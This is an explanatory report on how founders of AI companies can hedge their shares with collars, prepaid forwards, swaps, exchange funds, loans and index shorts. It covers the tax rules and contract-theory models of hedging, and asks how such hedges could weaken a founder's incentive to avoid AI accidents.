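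Longer collars can have a much higher cap. With the same volatility and interest rate, a three-year zero-cost collar with a $90 floor would have a cap of about $161. The bank shorts shares to protect itself, earns interest on the proceeds, and can pass this interest on to the founder as a higher cap. *Insiders' Use of Hedging Instruments* (Bettis, Bizjak and Kalpathy, 2009) studied American insiders' hedges between 1996 and 2006 and found that the median collar lasted about three years. The median floor was 10 percent below the share price and the median cap 41 percent above it.

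### Prepaid variable forwards

A collar on its own produces no cash. A prepaid variable forward gives similar protection and also pays the founder a large advance. The number of shares the founder later delivers depends on the share price at that time. The founder pledges the most shares that could be owed, in this case all one million.

Let N be that largest number, F the floor, C the cap and P the share price on the delivery date. The founder then owes:

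| Price on the delivery date | Shares to deliver | Example with F = $90 and C = $115 |
|---|---|---|
| At or below the floor | N | At $50, 1,000,000 shares worth $50 million |
| Between the floor and the cap | N × F / P | At $100, 900,000 shares worth $90 million |
| Above the cap | N × (F + P − C) / P | At $150, 833,333 shares worth $125 million |

Between the two limits, the founder hands over $90 million worth of shares and keeps the rest. Above the cap, the founder also hands over any gain beyond $115 a share, so the shares the founder keeps are never worth more than $25 million. Some contracts let the founder keep a percentage of those gains.

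The Tax Adviser's *Estate of McKelvey highlights potential tax pitfalls of variable prepaid forward contracts* breaks the contract into a put, a call and a loan. The loan equals the floor multiplied by the largest number of shares, or $90 million here. If the shares fall to $50, the founder settles a $90 million debt with shares worth $50 million, and the bank absorbs the other $40 million. Apart from interest, the founder loses $10 million, as with the collar. The founder is also less exposed if the bank fails, because the advance has already arrived, while the holder of a collar would still be waiting for the bank to pay $40 million.

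Bettis and colleagues put the usual advance at 80 to 90 percent of the shares' value, which would be $80 million to $90 million for this founder. Liberman and Sosner (2025) find in *A Brief Guide to Pricing and Taxation of Variable Prepaid Forwards* that the advance can exceed 90 percent and that the level of the floor has a large effect on it. The founder normally keeps the votes and dividends until delivery. Many contracts also let the founder keep the shares by paying the bank in cash on the delivery date.

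Forwards usually protect more fully than collars do. In Bettis and colleagues' sample, the median floor on a forward was only 1 percent below the share price on the day of the contract. With a floor at $100, the founder would lose nothing if the shares halved. In return, holders accepted a lower cap, at a median of 29 percent above the starting price.

### Equity swaps and exchange funds

An equity swap removes both gains and losses. In 1994, Bankers Trust arranged a five-year swap for Lorne Weil, the chief executive of Autotote, a maker of betting systems. Weil placed 500,000 shares worth $13.4 million with the bank, which took any rise in their price and bore any fall. In exchange, the bank paid him LIBOR, then a benchmark interest rate, minus two percentage points. The shares later fell 20 percent, which would have cost an unhedged holder about $2.7 million. Bettis and colleagues credit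 this transaction with helping to start an industry in hedges for insiders.

If the founder swapped the return on all one million shares and the price fell to $50, the bank would pay the founder $50 million. If the price rose to $150, the founder would owe the bank $50 million and would have to find that money without having sold any shares. A swap can therefore leave the founder short of cash when the company does well. The founder would keep the shares' voting rights.

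In an exchange fund, holders of different companies' shares contribute them to a partnership and receive an interest in the whole pool. Investment banks run most of these funds, which often have at least 50 members and sometimes as many as 500. Members usually have to stay for up to seven years and may pay a heavy penalty for leaving early. To avoid an immediate tax on contributions, the fund keeps at least a fifth of its assets in something other than marketable shares, often real estate. Through the fund's manager, members can still influence votes on the shares they contributed.

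Funds often limit how much each member can contribute, so they suit a founder who wants to shed part of a holding. Suppose a founder with $100 million of shares puts $10 million of them into a $1 billion fund. If the share price halves, the fund loses $5 million, and the founder bears 1 percent of that, or $50,000. The $90 million of shares that the founder kept loses $45 million. The fund would protect the founder less if its other members had contributed shares in AI companies, because an accident might lower the price of those shares too.

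### Loans secured on the shares

A loan also works as a hedge if the lender can claim only the shares. Suppose the founder borrows $60 million on those terms. If the shares are worth less than the debt when it falls due, the founder can hand them over and keep the cash. Ignoring interest, a fall to $50 then costs the founder $40 million instead of $50 million, and a fall to $20 costs $40 million instead of $80 million. The loan in effect contains a put with a strike price of $60, which the lender will charge for through the interest rate. The loan does not cap the founder's gains.

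This protection disappears if the lender can also pursue the founder's other assets. If the shares fell to $50, the founder would hand them over and still owe $10 million.

Most lenders try to avoid such losses. *NAVs meet margin loans* (Snelson and Edwards, 2024) explains that ordinary margin loans depend on daily prices and margin calls, which are demands for repayment or more collateral when the shares fall. Suppose the founder has borrowed $50 million and agreed to keep the loan below 60 percent of the shares' value. If the price falls to $80 a share, the loan reaches 62.5 percent of their value, and the lender can demand money while the shares still cover the debt. In a gradual decline, even a lender with no claim beyond the shares would therefore lose little, and the founder would gain little protection. The lender would lose most in a sudden collapse, such as one after an overnight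 accident.

A founder can combine a collar with a margin loan to get protection and cash. Salinger (2026), in *Between 2 concentrated-stock strategies, a clear winner*, reports on an academic paper that found the prepaid forward much more effective than this combination, although the forward is more complex and fewer investors have access to it. Lending limits may be part of the reason. Bettis and colleagues say that a holder borrowing to buy marketable securities can typically get only up to 50 percent of the value of a collared position. The founder could raise $50 million that way, compared with $80 million or more from a forward. For other purposes, the bank may lend up to 90 percent of the floor, or $81 million, which would remove most of the difference. The choice matters less to anyone relying on the founder's stake, because both arrangements leave the same exposure to the share price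 if they have the same floor and cap.

The table gives the founder's gain or loss under each contract, before premiums, interest, fees and tax.

| Contract | Shares fall to $50 | Shares rise to $150 | Cash at the start | Who votes the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Loses $50 million | Gains $50 million | None | Founder |
| Put at $90 | Loses $10 million | Gains $50 million | None | Founder |
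| Collar, $90 to $115 | Loses $10 million | Gains $15 million | None | Founder |
| Prepaid forward, $90 to $115 | Loses $10 million | Gains $15 million | $80 million to $90 million | Founder, until delivery |
| Equity swap | No change | No change | None | Founder |
| Exchange fund for $10 million of shares | Loses about $45 million | Gains about $45 million | None | Founder, partly through the fund's manager |
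| $60 million loan secured only on the shares | Loses $40 million | Gains $50 million | $60 million | Founder, unless the lender takes the shares |

### Hedging with a different asset

A founder who cannot hedge the company's own shares can short something that tends to move with them, such as an index of AI companies or a rival's shares. How much this cross-hedge protects the founder depends on the correlation r between the two prices, which is 1 if they always move together and 0 if they are unrelated.

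Suppose the founder shorts h dollars of the index for every dollar of the holding. Let σ₁ be the volatility of the founder's shares and σ₂ that of the index. The variance of the combined return, the square of its volatility, is

σ₁² − 2hrσ₁σ₂ + h²σ₂²

This is lowest when h = rσ₁/σ₂, the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the volatilities, which investors call beta. At that value of h, the variance is σ₁²(1 − r²), so the best cross-hedge removes a fraction r² of the original variance. With a correlation of 0.7, it removes 49 percent of the variance. Volatility, which is closer to what the founder would notice, falls by only 29 percent because it is the square root of variance.

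If the founder's shares have a volatility of 60 percent and the index 42 percent, the best hedge for the $100 million holding is to short $100 million of the index. This reduces the founder's typical gain or loss over a year from about $60 million to $43 million. That is poor protection for such a large position, and the founder could lose heavily on the short sale if AI shares in general rose while the company's shares did not.

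The formula describes ordinary price movements, and prices could move quite differently after an accident. If the company's shares halve and the index doesn't move, the founder still loses the full $50 million, so the hedge leaves the founder's stake in avoiding the accident intact. If the accident also scares investors away from AI and the index falls by 20 percent, the short sale earns $20 million and reduces the loss to $30 million. Shorting a rival could even increase the founder's stake. If customers moved to the rival after the accident and its shares rose by 10 percent, a founder who had shorted $100 million of them would lose $60 million in all. How a cross-hedge affects the founder's incentive to be careful therefore depends on how other companies' shares would respond to that particular accident, which a correlation calculated from normal trading may not show.

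### What the bank needs to do

A bank that writes a collar usually offsets its own risk by shorting the shares, so the founder's terms depend partly on the cost of borrowing them. In the Black–Scholes model, the bank would need to short about 540,000 shares at the start of the three-month collar, and close to the full million if the price fell far below the floor. At a borrowing fee of 5 percent a year, the initial position would cost the bank $2.7 million a year, which it would recover through a lower cap or a smaller advance.

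The fee for borrowing shares also affects the prices of exchange-traded options. Koon (2026), in *Borrowing fee is the variable that debunks theory that options predict future*, describes a study involving the finance professor Dmitriy Muravyev that attributes unusually expensive puts to this fee, though investors had long treated them as a sign that someone knew bad news was coming. Founders will therefore tend to pay more for protection when their company's shares are scarce and in demand among short sellers.

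It would be convenient for the bank to borrow the founder's own pledged shares, but the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, took the view that this turned the hedge into a taxable sale, according to Financial Advisor's *The Variable Prepaid Forward*. The bank then has to borrow shares elsewhere at a higher cost, which it includes in the price of the forward.

Stakes in private companies are harder still to hedge, because there may be no shares to borrow and no daily price to base a contract on. Mayer Brown's *The Intersection of NAV and Margin Loans* (2024) lists valuation, enforcement and liquidation among the difficulties of lending against a single illiquid asset. White & Case's *Margin loans come to private markets* describes how some lenders now make margin loans against private holdings anyway, by combining the terms of ordinary margin loans with those of loans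 to investment funds. Because the holding's value is uncertain, a cautious lender will lend only a small fraction of it. If it lent the founder $20 million against the $100 million holding and could claim only the shares, the founder would have no protection until the shares had lost four-fifths of their value. Some holders can hedge without a bank by shorting perpetual contracts, which track a share's price and have no expiry date, as *Perpetual Futures for Stocks* (2026) explains.

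### The tax on a near-complete hedge

American investors hold roughly $1 trillion in portfolios of one or a few stocks, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Ways to de-risk concentrated stock portfolios*, and many avoid selling because of the tax on their gains. A founder who sold $100 million of shares that had cost almost nothing would owe about $23.8 million in federal tax at the top rate for long-term gains. Until 1997, a founder could use a swap to give up the risk and put off the tax.

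Congress closed that route with the "constructive sale" rule in *§ 1259* of the Internal Revenue Code. Someone who holds shares at a gain now owes tax as if they had sold them if they short the same shares, enter a swap that offsets them, or agree to a forward that fixes both the price and the number of shares. The rule exempts a hedge that the holder closes within 30 days of the end of the tax year, as long as they then keep the shares for 60 days without reducing their risk of loss. It also exempts contracts to sell securities that have no ready market, if they settle within a year, which gives founders of private companies slightly more freedom to hedge.

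The rule doesn't apply to a collar if its floor and cap are far enough apart. Financial Advisor gives the usual gap as 20 percent. The founder's collar, from $90 to $115, has a gap of 25 percent of the starting price. A collar from $99 to $101 would remove nearly all of the founder's exposure and would probably count as a sale.

For forwards, the test is whether the number of shares to be delivered can vary enough. A 1997 Senate report, quoted in The Tax Adviser, exempted contracts in which that number is "subject to significant variation". The IRS's *Rev. Rul. 2003-7* (2003) applied this to a shareholder who received a fixed sum, pledged the most shares the contract could require and was free to substitute cash. In the founder's forward, the number could range from about 783,000 to one million.

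The tax rule therefore leaves a hedged founder with some exposure, but not necessarily to losses. A forward with a floor of $100 and a cap of $130 meets the requirement for variation even though only the founder's gains can vary. The founder would pay no tax at the start, lose nothing from an accident and still profit from a successful launch. This is arguably worse for safety than the swap that the rule discouraged, because a founder with a swap has no reason to hurry.

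Liberman and Sosner show that renewing a forward after a large fall in the share price can be expensive. Suppose the founder's contract ends with the shares at $50 and the founder wants to keep them. Buying out the old contract costs $50 million, while a new one might bring in an advance of $45 million. The founder also realises a $40 million gain on the put inside the old contract, and this gain is generally taxed at the higher short-term rate. A founder who can't afford this will deliver the shares instead. The shareholding visibly shrinks only at that point, perhaps three years after the founder stopped bearing losses below the floor.

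In 2007, Andrew McKelvey, the founder of the recruitment company Monster Worldwide, made prepaid forwards with two banks when its shares were at about $33 and $34. The contracts protected him if the price fell below $30. In 2008, after the financial crisis had cut the price to around $18, McKelvey, who was terminally ill, paid to extend the contracts to 2010 with the same floor and cap. The Tax Adviser presumes that he hoped to hold the shares until his death, when tax law would reset their cost to their current value and eliminate the gain. He died four months after the extension. A federal appeals court ruled in 2018 that the extension was a constructive sale, because when he made it there was less than a 15 percent chance that he would deliver fewer than the maximum number of shares. His estate and the IRS later agreed that the taxable gain on that sale was $102.4 million.

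## What contract theory says about incentives when the holder can hedge

A board that pays a manager in shares can grant extra shares to make up for those it expects the manager to hedge. That works if the bank that sells the hedge can see the manager's whole position. If the manager can hedge in secret, a larger grant may achieve nothing, because the manager will hedge the extra shares too. A small model shows why. It also shows that some hedges do no harm, because they remove only the effect of luck on the manager's pay.

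### Effort, luck and retained exposure

Suppose a company's output is e + ε, where e is the manager's effort and ε is luck, which averages zero and has variance V. Output is measured as value above what the company would be worth if the manager made no effort. The manager receives a salary plus a share b of output. Effort costs the manager ce²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The manager has constant risk aversion r, so the risk in bearing a share k of output is as bad as a certain loss of rVk²/2.

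Let k be the share the manager still bears after hedging. An extra unit of effort earns the manager k and costs ce, so the manager works until e = k/c. The size of the grant therefore affects effort only through the exposure the manager retains. "Effort" means anything burdensome to the manager that raises the value of the shares. That includes careful testing if an accident would hurt the share price enough, but in a close race it may instead include rushing.

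If nobody can hedge, the share that maximises the combined gain of company and manager is 1/(1 + rcV). A larger share would prompt more effort, but the added risk to the manager would outweigh the benefit. If c = 1 and rV = 3, the best share is a quarter, output is 0.25, and the combined gain after the costs of effort and risk is 0.125.

### Hedges that the bank can see

Now let the manager sell a share b − k of output to a bank. The bank sees how much the manager keeps, and competition forces it to pay exactly what it expects to receive. It expects output of k/c, so it pays (b − k)k/c. The manager expects another k × k/c from the retained share. These add up to bk/c, and the manager's gain after the costs of effort and risk is

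bk/c − k²/(2c) − rVk²/2

This is highest when b/c − k/c − rVk = 0, which gives

k = b / (1 + rcV)

The manager doesn't sell everything, because the bank pays less for every unit of output when the manager keeps less. The manager therefore bears the cost of putting in less effort.

In the example, the manager keeps a quarter of any grant. If the board overlooks hedging and grants a quarter of output, the manager keeps only a sixteenth, and the combined gain falls from 0.125 to about 0.055. The board can avoid this by grossing up the stake, which means dividing the exposure it wants by the fraction it expects the manager to keep. To leave the manager with a quarter, it grants all of the output in return for a lower salary or a payment from the manager. The manager then sells three-quarters to the bank and works as hard as if hedging were impossible. Çelen and Özertürk get this result for exclusive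 swaps, their term for swaps where the manager can deal with only one bank. They describe the arrangement as selling the firm to the manager.

On these numbers, a board that wanted a founder to have $100 million at risk would grant $400 million of shares and expect the founder to hedge $300 million. An outsider who saw only the grant would overestimate the founder's incentive fourfold. Dye and Sridhar (2016) warn researchers and journalists about this error in *Hedging Executive Compensation Risk through Investment Banks*. The error gets worse when boards anticipate hedging, because they then raise the stated stake to keep the effective one the same.

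Grossing up also has a limit. An exposure of a quarter is best for the company and the manager, but the model leaves out harm to everyone else, so the public might want the manager's exposure to be half. That would require a grant of twice the company's output, which ordinary shares can't provide.

Dye and Sridhar work out how a bank's fee affects the contract and the company's value. Suppose rcV is 0.5, so the best share without hedging is two-thirds, and the bank pays 20 percent less than the fair price. By their formulas, the board grants the manager 83 percent of output, the manager keeps 61 percent, and the company is worth about 9 percent less than it would be without the bank. In their model, such a swap never helps the company. It does no harm at a fair price, but at any worse price it lowers the company's value, because the company has to compensate the manager for the bank's fee.

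Gao (2010), in *Optimal compensation contracts when managers can hedge*, also predicts that boards tie pay more closely to performance when hedging is cheap. The same number of shares can therefore give managers at two companies different incentives, depending on how easily they can hedge. Bisin, Gottardi and Rampini (2008), in *Managerial Hedging and Portfolio Monitoring*, add that a board may deliberately overpay in options because of their tax advantages and let managers hedge part of the excess. Such hedging is part of the board's plan, so the manager breaks no promise by doing it.

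### Hidden hedges

A bank may see its own contract with the manager and know nothing about contracts with other banks. The price p of a unit of output then stays the same however much the manager sells in total. With a fixed price, the manager's gain is

k²/c + (b − k)p − k²/(2c) − rVk²/2

and keeping slightly more changes it at the rate k/c − rVk − p. Banks break even only if they guess correctly how much the manager will keep, so that p = k/c. The rate is then −rVk, which is negative whenever k is above zero. At every positive level of exposure, a manager who faces the price that banks can afford to pay wants to sell a bit more. If any hedging takes place, the only possible equilibrium in which everyone acts predictably is k = 0.

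Suppose c = 1, rV = 3 and the manager is granted the whole output. Suppose also that the banks expect the manager to keep a quarter and offer 0.25 per unit. The manager would gain 0.125 by keeping a quarter but 0.25 by selling everything. After selling everything, the manager has no reason to work, so the banks lose what they paid. They anticipate this and offer nothing for effort. The manager still sells everything, because the risk of keeping any exposure outweighs what it earns.

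The rate does not depend on the grant b. If the board doubles the grant, the manager sells twice as much and still retains no exposure. A fee on sales leaves the manager with some exposure but gives the board no more control over it. If selling each unit costs a fee t, the manager sells until the share kept, k, falls to t/(rV), where the benefit of shedding more risk, rVk, equals the fee. With a fee of 0.3, the manager keeps a tenth of output whether the board granted half of it or all of it.

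Complete unravelling also requires rcV to exceed 1. When the banks pay nothing for effort, a manager who keeps k gains (1/c − rV)k²/2 compared with selling everything. The gain is negative if rcV is above 1, so the manager sells everything. If rcV is below 1, the gain is positive, and the manager prefers to keep the whole grant and work. Çelen and Özertürk show that no hedging then takes place, even in secret, because a bank could tempt the manager only by paying for effort that would disappear as soon as the manager sold.

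Economists disagree about whether rcV is normally above or below 1. Dye and Sridhar assume throughout that it is below 1 and call this "typical" because a manager would then welcome a higher bonus rate at the same salary. But they also assume that a manager who makes no effort produces nothing on average. If the company would be valuable even without the manager's effort, the manager would usually welcome free shares even with rcV well above 1.

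The sizes of actual stakes also suggest that rcV is above 1. If it were below 1, the best share for an unhedged manager would be more than half the company. *Trading Away Incentives* (Colonnello, Curatola and Xia, 2022) puts the average ownership of chief executives at American public companies at about 1.2 percent after ten years in the job, or at most about 2.4 percent with options. If boards chose those stakes as the model recommends, rcV would be at least 40. This estimate is crude because boards have other reasons to keep stakes small, but it would have to be forty times too high for rcV to be below 1. A founder with a large fortune elsewhere might be an exception, because rich people usually mind a given loss less.

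### Visible trades without a commitment

Letting banks see every trade does not by itself prevent unravelling. Suppose a manager who owns the whole output sells three-quarters to a bank that can see the position. Once that bank has paid, the manager owns a quarter and faces the same choice again. Selling three-quarters of the remainder would leave a sixteenth, and a third such sale would leave a sixty-fourth. Each new sale harms the earlier buyers, who paid for effort that the manager no longer intends to make.

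DeMarzo and Urošević (2006), in *Ownership Dynamics and Asset Pricing with a Large Shareholder*, study this problem for an investor whose large holding gives her a reason to monitor a company. They compare her to a monopolist selling a durable good, who cannot keep the price up because customers expect a later discount. Unless she can commit to stop selling, she eventually sells down to the holding she would have chosen if her trades did not affect the price. If she can trade continuously, she sells down to that holding at once when the value she places on one more share falls as her holding grows, which in the small model means that rcV exceeds 1. The comfortable result for visible hedges therefore holds only when the holder makes a single, final trade.

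Bisin and colleagues doubt the assumption of a single trade for a different reason. The assumption requires banks to control a manager's other contracts better than the manager's employer can. If the board had that much control over those contracts, it could forbid the hedge.

### Inspecting portfolios after a bad result

In Bisin and colleagues' model, the manager can trade with any number of banks, and shareholders can inspect the manager's portfolio at a cost. The company has either a good result or a bad one. In their worked example, a diligent manager has a 75 percent chance of a good result and a lazy one has a 25 percent chance. Shareholders who find a hedge can confiscate what it pays, but the manager must still pay anything owed to the bank.

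In one model of managerial hedging, shareholders should inspect the manager's trades only after a bad result. A hedge takes money from the manager in good times and pays in bad times, so after a good result shareholders would find nothing to confiscate. If they inspect after at least 39 percent of bad results, they can use the same pay contract as if every trade were visible, and the manager chooses not to hedge. A diligent manager has a bad result a quarter of the time, so shareholders would inspect in about one period in ten. If they can also fine a manager who hedged, and the fine is about 7 percent of the pay due after a bad result, inspecting after 14 percent of bad results is enough.

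When shareholders inspect less often, the best contract pays a manager less after a bad result that is inspected than after one that is not, even if the inspectors find no hedge. If shareholders inspect a fifth of bad results and cannot impose a fine, the difference is about 7 percent. Paying uninspected managers more makes hedging less tempting, because an undetected hedge pays out only after a bad result with no inspection. The lower pay after an inspection also gives shareholders a financial reason to carry out the inspections they threatened. A board would find the difference hard to defend to an innocent executive, though, so it might prefer to inspect more often.

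This approach suits AI companies fairly well, because a serious incident is a natural time to examine the finances of the people who approved the release. But confiscation works only if the money can still be recovered. A collar pays after the shares have fallen, whereas a prepaid forward may have paid out years earlier, and the holder may have spent the money. An accident could also bankrupt the company that was supposed to inspect. The threat of confiscation is therefore weakest for the most serious accidents, unless someone outside the company can carry it out.

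Steeper pay can deter hidden hedging in this model, which seems to contradict the earlier result that a larger grant is useless. In the example, a board that never inspects must widen the gap between pay after good and bad results by about 11 percent to keep the manager from hedging. The banks know that a hedged manager will be lazy, so they value a promise of one dollar after a good result at 25 cents, although a diligent manager has a 75 percent chance of collecting it. Steeper pay makes hedging more expensive because it moves more of the manager's income into the outcome that banks undervalue.

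Bisin and colleagues assume, however, that a manager who owned the whole output would rather work than hedge fully and be lazy. This resembles the case where rcV is below 1 and the manager already has a good reason to keep the stake. If risk outweighs the reward for effort, tying pay more closely to output does not restore the incentive to work.

They also suggest paying managers performance bonuses that aren't tied in any simple way to the share price. Banks can easily hedge shares but will probably be reluctant to take on the risk of a bonus whose size a board decides. This favours safety bonuses and deferred cash over shares, provided the board measures the right things.

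### Hedges that remove only luck

In the trades described so far, the manager has sold exposure to both luck and the results of effort. A manager who instead trades an asset that moves only with the company's luck keeps the incentive to work. For example, if a rise in interest rates would lower the company's value, the manager could buy a contract that pays when rates rise, and would still lose as much as before from managing carelessly.

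As with any cross-hedge, the best position removes a fraction z of the variance equal to the square of the correlation, so the manager bears risk as if the variance were (1 − z)V. Effort is still k/c. Because the stake is now less of a burden, the board can afford a larger one, and the best share rises to

1 / (1 + rc(1 − z)V)

With rcV = 3 and an asset that removes half the variance, the best share rises from 25 to 40 percent. Effort rises by 60 percent, as does the combined gain of company and manager, from 0.125 to 0.2. Critics who object to all executive hedging overlook this benefit.

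Such an asset can also protect the stake against secret swaps. Çelen and Özertürk show that the manager stops wanting these swaps once rc(1 − z)V is below 1, which means z is above 1 − 1/(rcV). If rcV is 3, the asset has to remove two-thirds of the variance, which requires a correlation of about 0.82. If rcV is 40, as the ownership figures suggest, the correlation has to be nearly 0.99. No index is likely to track one company's luck that closely, and an asset that did would probably also track the effects of the manager's decisions.

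Removing luck can also make a manager less timid. A manager with much of their wealth in one company may turn down a good but risky project, or buy an unrelated business to smooth the company's results. If rV = 3 and the manager receives a quarter of output, they would give up as much as 0.0375 of expected output, or 15 percent of what their effort adds, to cut the variance by a tenth. Shareholders with many other investments would get little in return. If the manager could hedge half of the luck, they would give up at most 7.5 percent of what their effort adds.

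Shareholders clearly benefit from a less timid manager. The benefit is less clear for anyone worried about AI accidents, because the caution that shareholders consider wasteful might consist of delaying a release or abandoning a dangerous line of research. If the manager hedges against interest rates and general market swings, they have less reason to avoid projects whose risk the hedge can offset, but they keep the full financial reason to avoid an accident.

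Trades that have nothing to do with the company can still weaken a manager's incentives, because savings cushion the manager against a bad result. Bisin and colleagues find that a manager who can secretly save and borrow also needs some monitoring, though the effect is small. In a two-period version of their example, inspecting about 30 percent of bad results is enough to counter it, compared with about 35 percent when the manager can hedge the company's own results.

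### Hedging the market

Movement in the stock market as a whole is the easiest kind of luck to remove from executive pay. Economists have long argued that companies should do this by judging executives against an index, yet few companies do. Garvey and Milbourn (2003), in *Incentive Compensation When Executives Can Hedge the Market*, suggest that executives can get the same result by adjusting their own investments. This works less well for younger or poorer executives, who may lack the money to offset a large exposure and cannot sell their future earnings. Their earlier paper, *Market-Indexed Executive Compensation* (2001), gives another reason for companies not to index pay. Executives want some market risk because investors earn a premium for bearing it.

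Managers who can hedge one risk but not another may change what the company does. *Managerial hedging, equity ownership, and firm value* (Acharya and Bisin, 2009) gives the example of a drug company whose chief executive can spend money on inventing a new drug or on selling more of the existing ones. The new drug may fail for reasons that affect no other company, and the executive cannot hedge that risk. Sales of existing drugs rise and fall with demand for drugs in general, which also affects other companies, so the executive can offset some of that risk elsewhere. Even if both plans have the same expected profit and total risk, the executive will lean towards the existing drugs.

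Shareholders lose when an executive swaps the risk of a failed drug for market risk. They can easily spread the first risk by holding shares in many companies, but they cannot get rid of market risk, so they pay less for shares that carry more of it. A larger stake can make the problem worse, because the executive has more to gain from the swap. Acharya and Bisin show that boards may therefore do best to grant a smaller stake than they would if they could observe the executive's choice. Judging the executive against an index would not help, since the executive would lose nothing by adding market risk.

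If the same argument holds for AI, a company leader who can hedge the industry's risks will prefer dangers that all the companies share. Such a leader might consider it safer to train a system with the same methods as everyone else than to try an unfamiliar safety technique, even if the familiar methods could fail at every company at once. Acharya and Bisin do not model this case, because they assume that managers cannot trade shares of their own company or of others in its sector, and so can hedge market risk but not industry risk.

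### When an accident sinks the whole industry

The case for hedging luck assumes that the manager's effort doesn't affect the hedge's payoff. A founder who shorts an index of AI companies seems to meet this condition, because most movements in the index have nothing to do with the founder. The condition fails if an accident at the founder's lab would bring down the whole index, for instance by prompting strict regulation of every lab. The short position would then reward carelessness.

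In the model, let each unit of effort raise the value of one unit of the index by g, and suppose the manager shorts h units. Effort becomes

e = (k − hg) / c

If g is zero, the hedge removes only luck and leaves effort unchanged. If g is positive, every unit the manager shorts weakens the incentive. A founder is too small a trader to move the price of an index, so the founder does not pay for the lost effort, just as with a hidden hedge. Watching the founder's trades in the company's own shares would not reveal the index hedge.

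The founder from the first example holds $100 million of shares and can pay $1 million for testing that makes an accident three percentage points less likely. Suppose the founder has also shorted $100 million of an AI index.

| AI index after the accident | Founder's net loss | Value of the testing to the founder | Does the founder test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $50 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
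| Falls 20 percent | $30 million | $0.9 million | No |
| Falls 50 percent | None | None | No |

A minor accident might well not move the index. If AI Frontiers is right that a severe one would bring down AI shares generally, a founder with a sector hedge still has a financial reason to prevent embarrassing failures but much less reason to prevent catastrophic ones.

The sector hedge also changes how the founder weighs safety against speed. Suppose, as in the earlier race, that testing would delay the launch and take 5 percent off the value of the founder's shares. The delay helps rivals, so the index probably won't fall, and the founder still loses the full $5 million. If an accident would lower the index by 20 percent, the hedge reduces the value of the added safety to the founder from $1.5 million to $0.9 million. The net cost of testing therefore rises from $3.5 million to $4.1 million.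 Shorting $60 million of the company's own shares instead would reduce the net cost to $1.4 million. In a close race, the sector hedge is worse for safety than the direct hedge, although it looks more respectable.

Sector hedges also protect founders against accidents at other labs. For the founder of a small company, those accidents are largely a matter of luck. A leading lab can make them less likely by sharing its safety tools with rivals or supporting common standards, but a founder who profits when rivals fail has less reason to do either.

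Boards could still allow hedges against ordinary luck if they judged each one by what it would pay after an accident. Suppose the founder shorted $100 million of a broad index in which AI companies made up a tenth of the value. If an accident cut AI share prices by 20 percent and did not affect other shares, the index would fall 2 percent and the hedge would pay $2 million. The testing would still be worth $1.44 million to the founder, so the founder would go ahead with it. Shorting an index that excluded AI companies would weaken the incentive to test even less.

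The company could also forbid private hedges and adjust the founder's pay for market movements itself. Dye and Sridhar find that this is as good for the company as letting the executive hedge when banks charge fair prices, and better when they charge more. Adjusting pay also lets the board choose the index. They add that delegating the choice can sometimes benefit the company when executives know more than the board about how well a hedge works. In an AI company, however, executives may also know more about how far an accident would spread, which is a good reason not to let them choose.

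## What is known about executives who hedged their own shares

In the model of effort and luck, a manager who can hedge in secret will often hedge their whole stake. Few American executives reported any hedge, and most of those who did left the larger part of their stake unhedged. Shares in the hedgers' companies often did badly afterwards, probably because some of the hedgers had expected trouble. None of the research shows that hedging made an executive less careful.

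### How much insiders hedged

Nearly all the evidence comes from reports that directors, senior officers and large shareholders file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In *Managerial Ownership, Incentive Contracting, and the Use of Zero-Cost Collars*, Bettis, Bizjak and Lemmon (2001) found that the users of collars and equity swaps were generally high-ranking insiders, and that the contracts reduced their effective ownership by about 25 percent on average.

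An earlier version of that paper gave a figure of over a third of the insiders' holdings. The larger figure is probably the proportion of shares the contracts covered, and the smaller one the resulting drop in exposure, since a collar leaves the holder some exposure between the floor and the cap. On the assumptions used earlier, a three-year collar from $90 to $161 initially removes about 68 percent of a share's sensitivity to small price changes. If such collars covered 36 percent of a holding, they would reduce the holder's exposure by about 25 percent.

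The 2001 study covered only 85 collars at 65 companies. For their 2009 draft, Bettis and colleagues collected 2,010 hedges of four kinds from 1996 to 2006. They counted 1,181 hedgers at 911 companies, but those totals equal the sums of their yearly counts, so someone who hedged in two different years probably counts twice.

| Instrument | Reported hedges | Average share of the holding hedged | Median share | Hedgers who were chief executive or chairman |
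|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | 450 | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Prepaid forward | 983 | 28% | 18% | 28% |
| Exchange fund | 441 | 9% | 4% | 41% |
| Equity swap | 136 | 33% | 15% | 18% |

Collars were most popular in 2000, when insiders reported 131 of them. Forwards then overtook them, rising from 3 in 1999 to 227 in 2002, perhaps because they made it easier to raise cash. Most swap users were outside investors who owned more than a tenth of the company. The median collar covered $5.3 million of shares and the median forward $7.7 million, but a few very large contracts raised the averages to $36 million for collars and $45 million for forwards.

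*An Analysis of Insiders' Use of Prepaid Variable Forward Transactions* (Jagolinzer, Matsunaga and Yeung, 2007) found a similar proportion in a sample of 203 forwards at 100 companies. On average, the contracts covered 30 percent of the insider's wealth in the company, or $22 million, far more than insiders typically sell on the open market.

A hedge of this size weakens a stake but doesn't cancel it. Suppose the founder with $100 million of shares puts a collar with a $90 floor on 31 percent of them. If an accident halves the share price, the founder loses about $38 million instead of $50 million. The $1 million of extra testing from the first example is then worth $1.1 million to the founder, so the founder still pays for it. But some insiders hedged far more than the average, and those who hedged again in later years could have ended up with less exposure than the yearly figures show.

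### What happened to the shares

Insiders tended to hedge after their shares had done well. In the year before a collar, the shares beat those of similar-sized companies in the same industry by an average of 40 percentage points. The lead was 17 points before a forward and 37 points before an exchange fund. A run-up gives even someone with no private information a good reason to hedge, because it leaves more of their wealth in one company.

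Share returns over the following year varied with the instrument, and the apparent size of any fall depends on the comparison. The table gives the average return over 250 trading days, alone and then relative to three benchmarks.

| Instrument | Return | Against the market | Against peers of similar size and industry | Against peers with similar insider sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collar | −8% | −8% | −22% | −8% |
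| Prepaid forward | +5% | +1% | −8% | −9% |
| Exchange fund | +27% | +19% | +11% | +9% |
| Equity swap | +4% | −8% | −29% | +11% |

The 22-point shortfall after collars probably overstates what the insiders knew. The peers' shares had not usually risen as much beforehand, and shares that have risen sharply may fall back for reasons unrelated to insiders. Peers whose insiders had sold similar amounts of stock are a fairer comparison, because their shares had risen about as much. Compared with them, the shortfall is 8 points, and a gap of that size would appear by chance about 8 percent of the time. More collars also date from 2000, when the stock market began a long decline, than from any other year. Matching by broad industry group removes only part of the effect of that decline.

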